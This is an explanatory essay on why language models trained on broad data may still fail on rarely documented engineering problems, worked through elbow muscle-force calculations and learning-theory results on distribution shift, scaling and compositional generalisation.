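# Why broad training does not guarantee that neural networks can solve rarely documented engineering problems

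## What makes an engineering problem rare in training data, with a joint force as the example

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called parameters. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that predict the next word in a text, and engineers use them to derive equations and write simulation code. Developers train these models on trillions of words. Some engineering subjects appear often in that text, while others hardly appear because few people have written about them or few measurements exist. Quantitative biomechanics, the calculation of forces inside the moving body, is partly affected by both problems. The mechanics is more than three centuries old and every physics course teaches it, but a practitioner also needs facts about a particular person's muscles, most of which have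 no published value.

Training proceeds in small steps. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. For a language model the right answer is whatever word actually came next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the quantity that training drives down as the empirical risk:

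R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and the sum runs over n training examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ. A user cares instead about the true risk, which is the expected loss over the cases met in use. A low empirical risk is good evidence of a low true risk only if n is large and the training examples come from the same source as the later cases, in the same proportions.

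A model's training distribution is the mix of examples it learned from, including how often each kind occurs. Most commercial developers keep theirs secret. The company Reflection outlines one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from web pages, program code, and science and mathematics material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a mix of about 6 trillion tokens that is 76.1% web pages and includes a new collection of academic PDFs. The Olmo developers considered a source only if it could yield enough tokens to affect the model at that scale. A laboratory's two hundred test reports on a single joint would not qualify on their own, however good they were.

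A test case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Tamang and colleagues write inputs as X and answers as Y, and there is no shift if the joint distribution P(X,Y) is the same in training and in use. Since P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), a shift can come from either factor. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer.

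Both kinds of shift can occur in a model of the elbow. Suppose a network has learned to predict the force in the biceps from the weight in the hand and its distance from the joint. If all its training examples had loads under 10 kg and someone enters 30 kg, the inputs have shifted, but the law relating them to the force is the same. If the next patient's tendon attaches closer to the joint, the same weight at the same distance needs a larger muscle force, which is a concept shift. Newton's laws still hold, but the inputs don't include where the tendon attaches. A good deal of concept shift in engineering probably comes from a missing variable like this rather than a new law.

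For rare problems, it can be unclear whether only the inputs have changed or also the rule that relates inputs to answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift compares the training relation with the test relation at the same inputs. Where the training data have no examples, the training relation is undefined, so the measured shift could take any value. The paper instead matches test inputs with nearby training inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. It then compares the answers across the matched pairs and uses the result to derive a bound on the error. Nobody can say whether the rule changed for an untried kind of joint, because the training data never established a rule for it.

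Language models seldom face a problem with no related examples, because their training data are broad enough to include something resembling almost any engineering problem. Coverage describes whether the data contain examples close to the problem, and how many. Subjects with very few examples make up the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain why models have difficulty with the long tail. On average, a fact's contribution to parameter updates is proportional to how often the fact occurs, so a rare fact produces sparse, irregular updates that later batches of more common material often overwrite. Badhe et al. also warn against equating rarity with a low count. A technical procedure can be scarce even when its subject is mentioned often, because the texts leave the procedure out.

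### Three ways to be rare

Engineering problems can be rare in training data for at least three reasons, and more text would help with only some of them.

An engineering problem is thinly documented when people can solve it but have written little about how. Tyre mechanics is an example. *TechRAG* (2026), which describes a tool that searches technical literature for a language model, starts from the premise that general models lack deep coverage of niche and proprietary engineering, and so give generic answers that miss the assumptions of tyre and vehicle dynamics. The paper assumes this gap and does not measure it, but it is easy to see how one could arise. Tyre makers keep their test reports private because they are commercially valuable. Other know-how was never written down. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, call this institutional knowledge, which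 only experts hold and a model can get only by asking them. Even asking has limits, because experts find much of their tacit knowledge hard to put into words, which is the starting point of *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes the same loss in software engineering, where the intent behind a design may survive only in a project's oral history, which no AI tool can access.

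Many commercial packages for biomechanical simulation do not let researchers see or modify the details of the method, according to Uhlrich, Uchida and colleagues in *Ten steps to becoming a musculoskeletal simulation expert*. Even published material may be missing from training data. For example, *9.6 Forces and Torques in Muscles and Joints*, a section of a free OpenStax physics textbook, carries a notice that forbids training a language model on the book without written permission.

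A problem can also be rare because few trustworthy measurements exist to put into the method or check its result against, even though the method itself may be in every handbook. Surgeons treat some damaged wrists by removing or fusing several of the small bones, which changes the leverage of the muscles, or their moment arms. *Surgical Simulations Based on Limited Quantitative Data* measured these moment arms in eight cadaver arms, first intact and then after each of two such operations. *Muscle force distribution of the lower limbs during walking in diabetic individuals* used a generic body because no data existed on the typical muscle and bone properties of people with diabetes. Such data are scarce mostly because they are hard to collect. Measuring a moment arm takes a donated limb and a careful dissection, and direct readings of the force in a living knee come from a small number of patients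 with instrumented implants. Cooper and colleagues use the term "experimental knowledge" for what no document or expert contains until someone runs the experiment, and training on more text can't supply it.

A topic can have many publications but few measurements. Uhlrich and colleagues count a thousandfold increase since 1970 in yearly publications on musculoskeletal models and simulation, and note that thousands of studies have used one open-source model from 1990. A network trained on all of those studies may well get the same anatomical values again and again.

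Finally, a problem can be rare because it combines well-documented parts that seldom occur together. Uhlrich and colleagues mention assistive devices that nobody has built yet. Walking and electric motors each have a large literature, but there is none on a new device's particular motor strapped to a particular leg, and the designer wants to know the muscle forces before any data exist. Badhe and colleagues see a similar pattern in language, where models can lose track of syntax when a speaker mixes two languages in one sentence, even though both languages are in the data. Engineering combinations should be easier in one respect, because mechanics has explicit rules for putting parts together (forces add, moments add), and a model that actually applies those rules does not need to have seen the combination before.

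A single job can be rare in all three ways, as a powered brace for a diabetic patient would be.

### One muscle, then two

Suppose a person holds the upper arm vertical and the forearm level, with a 5 kg mass in the hand, 0.35 m from the elbow. The forearm has a mass of 1.5 kg, centred 0.15 m from the elbow. Each weight tends to turn the forearm downwards. The size of that turning effect, the moment, is the force times its perpendicular distance from the joint:

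M = (5 × 9.81 × 0.35) + (1.5 × 9.81 × 0.15) ≈ 19.37 N·m

or about 19.4 N·m. If the arm is to stay still, the muscles have to supply the same moment the other way. Let the biceps do it alone, with a moment arm (the distance from its line of pull to the centre of the joint) of 0.04 m. The muscle force is then 19.37 / 0.04, about 484 N, nearly ten times the weight of the load. Since the muscle pulls the forearm up with 484 N and the two weights pull it down with 64 N, the bone of the upper arm must press down on the forearm with the difference, about 420 N. That is the joint contact force, the force with which the surfaces of the joint press on each other.

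None of this is rare in training data. OpenStax solves nearly the same problem with a 4 kg load and a 2.5 kg forearm, and gets forces of 470 N in the biceps and 407 N at the joint. The problem is easy because it assumes a single working muscle, a relaxed triceps and an elbow bent at a right angle.

Reducing only the moment arm from 0.04 m to 0.03 m raises the muscle force by a third, to about 646 N. A one-centimetre error is plausible because moment arms vary with elbow position and between people. *The isometric functional capacity of muscles that cross the elbow* (Murray, Buchanan and Delp, 2000) reports that the biceps moment arm averages 3.7 cm over the range of elbow positions and peaks at 4.7 cm, based on ten arms from nine cadavers. *Variation of muscle moment arms with elbow and forearm position* reports that the flexion moment arms of the elbow muscles change by at least 30% over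 95 degrees of motion. In *Scaling of peak moment arms of elbow muscles*, a distance on the skeleton accounts for 55% to 88% of the variation in peak moment arm between specimens for three elbow muscles, including the biceps, so bone size does not fully predict the moment arm.

*A Performance Comparison of Forcemyography and Electromyography in Muscle Force Estimation* (Centracchio, Parlato and colleagues, 2026) uses a single biceps moment arm of 33.5 mm for all ten participants, in a simplified model that ignores the weight of the forearm and every muscle except the biceps. This simplification does no harm there because the reported errors concern the force at the wrist. In the present example, that moment arm would give a muscle force of 578 N. Sparto once urgently asked colleagues on a biomechanics mailing list for the moment arms of the biceps, triceps and brachialis.

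A test question that leaves out the moment arm has no single right answer. If a model answers 484 N and the answer key lists 646 N, the question is at fault, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the model has the rare knowledge.

The larger difficulty arrives with a second muscle. The brachialis lies beneath the biceps and also bends the elbow, with an average arm of 2.1 cm in the measurements of Murray and colleagues; call it 0.02 m. The balance of moments becomes

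0.04 F₁ + 0.02 F₂ = 19.37

with F₁ for the biceps and F₂ for the brachialis. One equation cannot fix two forces. The pair 484 N and 0 N satisfies it, and so do 300 N and 369 N, or 0 N and 969 N. The joint force is F₁ + F₂ − 64, so it runs from 420 N to 905 N across these solutions, with the same load, the same posture and the same total moment throughout. This is muscle redundancy: more muscles cross a joint than the equations of motion can determine, so many sets of muscle forces fit the same motion.

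To pick one solution, modellers add a rule for how the body shares the load. A common rule minimises the sum of squared muscle stresses, where stress is force divided by the muscle's cross-sectional area A. *Integrated System for Monitoring Muscular States during Elbow Flexor Resistance Training* applies this rule to the muscles that bend the elbow. Minimising (F₁/A₁)² + (F₂/A₂)² while holding the moment at 19.37 N·m makes each muscle's force proportional to its moment arm times A². With the average areas from Murray and colleagues, 5.1 cm² for the biceps and 5.4 cm² for the brachialis, the biceps force is 378 N and the brachialis force is 212 N. Cubing the stresses instead changes the forces to 350 N for the biceps and 269 N for the brachialis.

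| Assumption | Biceps (N) | Brachialis (N) | Joint (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biceps alone, arm 0.04 m | 484 | 0 | 420 |
| Biceps alone, arm 0.03 m | 646 | 0 | 582 |
| Both, least sum of squared stresses | 378 | 212 | 526 |
| Both, least sum of cubed stresses | 350 | 269 | 555 |
| Brachialis alone, arm 0.02 m | 0 | 969 | 905 |

These figures leave out the other muscles that bend the elbow and the limit on each muscle's force. Working programs include those limits, which would rule out the last row and perhaps others. Even so, the calculated joint force differs by more than 100 N between the textbook and squared-stress versions, and mechanics alone does not determine which rule to use. The simplest candidate, minimizing total activation, would assign the whole load to the biceps here. *Computationally efficient modeling of proprioceptive signals in the upper limb for prostheses* notes that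 this rule is quick to solve but does not match people's actual muscle activity, and that researchers have no clear agreement on the best criterion for all joints, motions and loads.

Electrical recordings from the muscles narrow the estimate of the joint force slightly, but also complicate it. *Muscular coordination of biceps brachii and brachioradialis in elbow flexion* found that with the palm turned down, the brachioradialis, another elbow muscle, contributes more, while the activation of the biceps stays constant. The equation above includes neither hand position nor the triceps, which straightens the arm. If the triceps pulls with 100 N on a moment arm of 0.02 m, as it might in a tense person, the biceps needs another 50 N to hold the load. The joint force then rises by 150 N, although a camera and a set of scales would show no difference.

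### From the elbow to a moving body

For a person walking or throwing, the calculation has to be done at every instant and in three dimensions. The usual procedure has five steps, and each adds its own assumption.

The first step is motion capture, in which cameras record the positions of markers on the skin. These markers only roughly follow the bones underneath, although the method assumes they move together. *From Joint Loading to Osteoarthritis* (Stańczak, Kacprzak and Hagner-Derengowska, 2026) lists skin motion and the choice of bony landmarks among the reasons why values from different protocols are not interchangeable. Inverse kinematics then uses a model of how each joint can move to find the joint angles that best fit the markers. The axis of a real knee shifts as it bends, so a hinge, the easy choice of model, is only an approximation.

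Inverse dynamics works back from the motion and the external forces to the net turning moments at the joints. Stańczak and colleagues give the governing equation as

M(q) q̈ + C(q,q̇) q̇ + G(q) = τ

where q stands for the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ for their speeds and accelerations, M for the masses and how they are distributed, C for effects that depend on speed, G for gravity and τ for the net loads at the joints. The still elbow is the special case in which everything but gravity drops out. The assumption here is that the body consists of rigid segments of known mass. Errors from the earlier links also start to bite. Suppose the tracking is off by 2 m/s² in the upward acceleration of the hand. Treating the load and the forearm as point masses, that adds 3.7 N·m to the elbow moment and 92 N to the biceps, for a movement that never took place. The measured forces, masses and accelerations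 in fact rarely agree with one another. OpenSim, a widely used open-source simulator, closes the gap with what Uhlrich and colleagues describe as residual forces, fictitious pushes that make Newton's second law balance, and then tries to keep them small.

The fourth link divides the moments among the muscles, which is the two-muscle elbow problem on a larger scale. The shoulder and elbow model in *A Matlab toolbox for scaled-generic modeling of shoulder and elbow* has 42 muscles and 11 equations, and the leg in *A fair and EMG-validated comparison of recruitment criteria, musculotendon models* has 43 muscles to drive 6 independent motions. The added assumption is the cost function, the quantity that the body supposedly minimises. Most studies solve this problem separately at each instant. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *Advances in flexible multibody dynamics of human musculoskeletal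 systems* that this neglects how a muscle's force builds up and has to balance the pull of its tendon. Some researchers replace part of the cost function with electrical recordings from the muscles, which captures opposing muscles better but introduces calibration and measurement errors.

The joint contact force comes last. It is the sum of the forces that the muscles and the segment's weight and motion exert through the joint. To predict wear or damage, the modeller must also assume how the load spreads over the cartilage. Stańczak and colleagues point out that a calculation can get the local stress wrong even when the total force is right, which matters when grading a model's answers.

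A language model could fail on this chain because of its length, even if each of the five steps were as familiar as the textbook elbow. If it got each step right 95% of the time, independently, it would get the whole chain right only 77% of the time. A test of the effect of rarity must therefore keep the number of steps fixed and vary how well the training data cover the case. It must also state the moment arms and the cost function, or accept any defensible choice of them.

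The training data surely includes many examples of the textbook calculation of force at the elbow. It probably doesn't include the calculation for a particular patient's wrist after surgery, in a movement nobody has recorded, although the physics is the same. Competence on common problems may or may not carry over to such calculations. For example, a model trained on many one-muscle arm problems may still use a single equation when a second muscle is acting but the problem doesn't mention it, even though one equation is no longer enough.

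## What learning theory promises outside the training data

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on training examples carries over to new ones. Its standard results assume that both come from the same distribution, and a calculation for an unusual patient breaks that assumption. Other results allow for different distributions, but only under conditions that are difficult to check when a problem is rare.

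### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that answer yes or no, for instance to the question of whether a joint contact force exceeds 500 N. The classifier learns in a source domain, where answered examples are plentiful, and then has to work in a target domain, where there are few or none. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

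target error ≤ source error + ½ d(source, target) + λ

Both errors are fractions of cases that the classifier gets wrong. The divergence d measures how much the inputs in the two domains differ, as far as classifiers of the chosen type can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree with each other at some rate in the source and some rate in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it doesn't require the correct answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source plus target) that any single classifier of that type could reach. If λ is large, no one classifier suits both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a classifier that works well in the target.

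To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h\* the one that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Suppose a classifier trained on people walking has a source error of 0.02, and the target is the same people climbing stairs, with d = 0.2 and λ = 0.03. The target error is then at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15. If the target is instead patients with an unusual reconstruction of the joint, and d rises to 1.7, the bound becomes 0.02 + 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.90. The bound still holds, but a coin toss would have a lower expected error than 90%, and the classifier's real error could be 3% or 80%. With a slightly larger d, the bound would exceed 1 and rule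 out no error rate at all.

In practice, even these figures are unattainable. Computing λ requires answers from the target domain, which are missing where measurements are scarce. The omitted sampling term is also large. It depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For a VC dimension of only 10, with 1,000 unanswered cases from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.6. Reducing it to 0.05 requires about two million cases per domain, and large neural networks are much more flexible than a classifier with a VC dimension of 10.

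A cleverer learning method can't remove the need for λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with a hundred source points, all with the answer "no", that alternate along a line with a hundred target points, all with the answer "yes". The allowed classifiers answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. The source and target inputs are almost indistinguishable (d = 0.02), and since each point has one fixed answer, this counts as pure covariate shift. Yet any classifier that is perfect on the source gets at least 99 of the 100 target points wrong. Here λ is 0.99, and the bound correctly comes to 1. The paper also proves that, without answers from the target, covariate shift plus similar inputs cannot guarantee success for any algorithm, and neither can covariate shift plus a small λ. Giving more weight to training examples that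 resemble the target doesn't fix this either, since it can help in one task and do serious damage in another with identical training data.

Two groups of patients whose tendons attach in different places, as in the earlier elbow example, could present a similar trap.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems sound more pessimistic. One version, explained by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, states that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples if the average runs over all possible yes-or-no problems. For example, if two untested implants can each be safe or unsafe, there are four possible combinations. Any prediction gets both implants right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, for an average of 50%.

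The no free lunch theorem averages over every possible assignment of answers with equal weight, and nearly all of those assignments are noise. The theorem is therefore weak support for the common argument that each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. Goldblum and colleagues make the point about noise precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in half a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. Real data are far more compressible than most strings. In the group's experiments, networks designed for images did better than chance on tabular data about airline delays and clicks, and the language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences that short expressions can generate.

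Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorems assume a learner works from data alone, whereas many standard algorithms also take in a model, which represents a bias about what rules to expect. One can justify such an algorithm relative to its model. In mechanics, a bias towards short rules is strongly supported because the same few equations hold for every elbow. This bias helps less with a particular person's moment arms, which bone size only partly predicts.

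So the theorems imply neither that a general-purpose network must fail in a rare field nor that it will succeed there. Goldblum and colleagues explicitly treat out-of-distribution test cases as a separate question.

### How a small field vanishes in the average

Suppose a fraction p of all documents contains some item, and a developer draws n documents independently. The chance that none of them contains the item is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 37% for a million documents, 5% for three million, and 0.005% for ten million.

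A training set is much more likely to miss a combination of topics than to miss either topic alone. Suppose two topics each appear in one document out of a thousand, independently of each other. In a million documents, each topic appears about a thousand times. The chance that any given document covers both is one in a million, so there is a 37% chance that none of them does.

A modern training set, by contrast, almost never lacks a whole field. A field that made up one token in ten million would still have 2.4 million of the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection reports for its model. But at 8,000 tokens each, that is only about 300 papers, and many of them probably repeat the same material. Because the tokens come in whole documents, they are far from independent draws, and a particular fact can easily be absent from all 300 papers.

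The loss hides such a field almost completely. Language-model developers usually measure loss in nats. A fall of 2 nats on a token means that the model assigns the correct token about 7.4 times the probability it did before, which would be a very large improvement for an entire field. If the field supplies one token in ten million, the overall loss falls by

2 × 0.0000001 = 0.0000002 nats

An overall loss of 2 nats would become 1.9999998. No developer would notice this change, and it would barely advance the training objective, which is to lower the same average. The average can also drop a good deal while the model gets no better at problems in that field, so even the recent faster decline in pretraining loss is weak evidence of progress on any one small subject.

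### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), gives a more detailed account of when a network would learn a rare skill. It is a hypothesis, meant to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models and data grow while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues suppose that knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not learned. Networks learn the most frequently useful units first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

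p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here p_k is the fraction of examples that call for the k-th most common skill, and α sets how fast the frequencies fall off. If each missing skill adds the same loss to the examples that need it, a network with the n most common skills has excess loss proportional to n^−α. The smooth curve is then an average over many small jumps.

To bring in the amount of data, assume that a network needs τ examples of a skill before it can learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill that the network learns satisfies

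D · p_n = τ, which gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

When D grows tenfold, the lowest learnable frequency, τ/D, falls to a tenth of its value. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.083 from Pythia, a family of open language models. With that α, a model trained on ten times the data learns 8.4 times as many skills, but its excess loss falls by only 16%.

The theory predicts that a network learns any single skill either completely or not at all. The table uses illustrative values of 1,000 for τ and ten billion for D.

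| Frequency of the skill | Examples at first | Tenfold data, same mix | Tenfold data, no new text on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | 2,000 (learned) | 20,000 (learned) | 2,000 (learned) |
| 1 in 25 million | 400 | 4,000 (learned) | 400 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The last column matters most for a thinly documented field. The derivation assumes that ten times the data contains ten times as much on every subject. If the developer already has every paper on the wrist operation and adds only general web pages, the amount of material on the operation stays the same and its share of the training data shrinks. In this framework, training on the same papers again doesn't help either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) states in its own derivation that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

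The model works well on the artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it, but the evidence from language models is less clear. For the artificial task, they trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits hold an odd number of ones. The subtasks had power-law frequencies, and with more data the networks learned more of them, each suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. In the Pythia language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. When the researchers grouped tokens by the parameter changes that would improve their prediction, the group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, where the theory predicts −1.08. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

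They also worried that some of the sudden drops might be noise, since they had only one run per model size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since reported repeated runs in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, fell within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. In the examples they compared, the fall came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. They could reconstruct most of the shape of the overall loss curve from the distribution of these learning times alone. They also made the validation loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned next. This is good evidence for stepwise learning, but a sudden drop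 in the loss on one token isn't necessarily a new skill, and the results don't show that frequency alone determines when a token is learned.

How quickly a network learns a skill may depend on more than the skill's frequency. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization hypothesis for treating skills as independent and leaving their dependencies unexplored. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add those dependencies to the formula. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the skill's frequency and κ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but it is easy for a network that can already square a number. On artificial tasks of equal difficulty, networks tended to learn the more frequent ones first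 (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). When some tasks built on others, the order changed with the mix of tasks. If the dependent tasks were common enough, the networks mostly learned them directly, before the tasks they built on. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on large language models.

If κ matters as much as they propose, a network may need far less text to learn a rare skill than the table suggests. A network that had learned to balance moments from common problems would need little further training to solve the two-muscle elbow, and cutting κ to a tenth would save as much training time as making the skill ten times more frequent in the data.

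Two other papers weaken parts of the original account. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule, and Wang and colleagues, like most developers, used a different one. This objection affects predictions of learning speed more than the threshold of τ examples. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measurable statistics of the language to predict how fast loss falls as data increases, without any discrete skills. Its predictions match experiments closely, so a smooth power law is not in itself evidence for quanta.

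### Rare problems made of common parts

A network may not need examples of a rare problem if it can learn the problem's parts separately. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) proves a version of this for linear models, where the answer is a weighted sum of the features present in each example. A few features are common, most are rare, and the model has to learn all the weights.

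Many training examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the weights of those features. Most of the others add just one rare feature, so subtracting the contribution of the common features gives the rare feature's weight. This method works for turning moments at a joint because they add. Suppose the forearm accounts for 2.2 N·m, as in the earlier elbow example. One recording with an unusual brace gives a total of 7.2 N·m, so the brace contributes 5.0 N·m. Another, with a rare kind of wrist weight, gives 3.7 N·m, so the wrist weight contributes 1.5 N·m. With both attached, the total must be 8.7 N·m, even though no recording includes both.

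With measurement noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t rare features that each appeared once is roughly σ²t plus small terms. If the typical noise in the example is 0.1 N·m, combining two rare parts adds an error of about 0.14 N·m.

The guarantee assumes that the true relation is linear, that features occur independently, and that every rare feature in the test appeared at least once in training. Frequencies must also fall off fast enough that rare features seldom share an example, a requirement that is stricter when the data are noisy. Without noise, the theorem covers most of the rare features that appeared in training, but not necessarily all.

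Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on a task where the answer is the sum of three images. Ordinary digits stood for themselves, while each of ten unfamiliar characters had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared only once in training. The test combined two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. A network that received the three images stacked as colour channels had a test loss of 23, even though its training loss was only 0.002. The first network also relied on memorising, and its test loss rose to 2.9 when the researchers discouraged this with a penalty on large weights.

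These results are encouraging, but the successful networks were built to process the parts separately. A low training loss did not indicate which network could combine them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that memorising single examples can hurt when a rare feature has a wrong label, such as a misprinted moment arm in the only paper on an operation.

Addition stops working once the parts affect each other. In the elbow example, the biceps alone needs 484 N to hold the load and the brachialis alone needs 969 N. Together, under the rule of least squared stress, they need 378 N and 212 N. Nobody could get the second pair by adding or averaging the first, because each muscle's share depends on every other muscle present:

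Fᵢ = M rᵢAᵢ² / Σ rⱼ²Aⱼ²

where M is the moment, r a moment arm and A a cross-sectional area. A learner that needed examples of each interaction would soon run out of data. A leg model with 43 muscles has 903 pairs and 12,341 triples of muscles.

A learner that has acquired the formula doesn't have this problem, since it can apply it to any number of muscles. But the theorem doesn't cover this kind of composition, and it can't be used to tell whether a network has learned the formula or a set of sums that happened to fit the training cases.

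### Interpolation and extrapolation

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that networks generalise within the distribution of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He traces the argument to his 1998 paper, which reported such failures on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. His newer evidence is an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's model Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version.

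The puzzle is a poor test of how models handle rarely documented problems because, as Marcus himself points out, the web is full of code that solves it. Eight discs take 255 moves, and errors add up as they do in the five-step joint calculation. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, nearly a quarter of attempts would fail. According to one of the study's lead authors, giving the models the algorithm did not help them, which also suggests that the problem was carrying out a long procedure more than a lack of knowledge. Commenters on the column reported that other models had solved the puzzle with eight and nine discs. These objections don't affect the older argument, which doesn't rest on the puzzle.

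Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue against the idea that networks succeed by interpolating. They count a new case as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. With one variable, such as a load between 0 and 10 kg, most new cases fall inside. With d variables, a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball shows that keeping new cases inside takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples, or roughly 11 trillion for 100 variables. The researchers also tested the internal features of a trained image network. With 10 features at a time, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs. Since such networks classify images well, the researchers conclude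 that deployed models extrapolate all the time and that extrapolation is not a sign of failure.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that they looked in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images in that smaller space. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, and it was a stronger predictor in better networks. His networks were small and classified only digits and simple photographs.

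The two sides are partly talking about different things. A new photograph of a cat can lie outside the convex hull of the training photographs and still come from the same distribution, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the distribution stays the same. Balestriero and colleagues therefore refute the claim that networks fail whenever they leave the hull, but Marcus doesn't claim that. His own thesis is hard to test when the training data are secret, because outsiders can't establish beforehand whether a problem lies within the distribution. If they count every failure as proof that the problem lay outside it, no result could contradict him.

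Closeness to the training data is a more useful idea, but it depends on how a network represents the problem. A problem about a new powered brace on a diabetic patient's leg may be far from every training document in wording and details, but it is close to a textbook exercise when represented as a sum of moments about a joint. Researchers need to know exactly what a network trained on to find out which kind of closeness predicts its errors.

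## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

Researchers who train small models from scratch on artificial data know the full training distribution. They write a program that generates every example, decide which kinds to leave out of training, and then test the model on those kinds. If two groups of models differ only in their training data, a consistent difference in their results must come from the data. However, the tasks are puzzles with letters and numbers, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

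### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much of a family of tasks a model has to see before it can handle the rest. Each task is a rule with ten weights that turns ten input numbers into one answer:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The turning moment at a joint is a weighted sum of muscle forces, with moment arms as the weights. The model is given 49 solved examples of one such rule and must solve a 50th by in-context learning, that is, without any change to its parameters. Without noise, ten examples are generally enough to find ten weights by ordinary algebra, so the model has all the information it needs, even for a rule unlike any in training.

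The squares of the weights always add up to 1, so each rule is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, which is easier to picture as an ordinary globe. Neighbouring points are rules that give similar answers. The training rules all come from a cap around the North Pole, and the angle φ from the pole to the edge of the cap gives its size. At 90° the cap is the northern hemisphere, at 120° it reaches latitude 30° south, and at 180° it covers the whole globe. The rule at the South Pole has the same weights as the rule at the North Pole but with every sign reversed, as if every muscle that bends the joint now straightened it.

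Goddard's group trained twelve models on rules from caps of 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, and tested each in narrow bands out to the far side of the sphere. Models with smaller caps did well on new rules inside the cap and worse outside it. Once the cap reached about 120°, the error was low everywhere, even near the South Pole, where the closest training rule was at least 55° away.

A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the surface lies near the equator. The 6% left out in ten dimensions are the rules least like the centre of the training set. The threshold was near 120° in both cases, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of rules covered.

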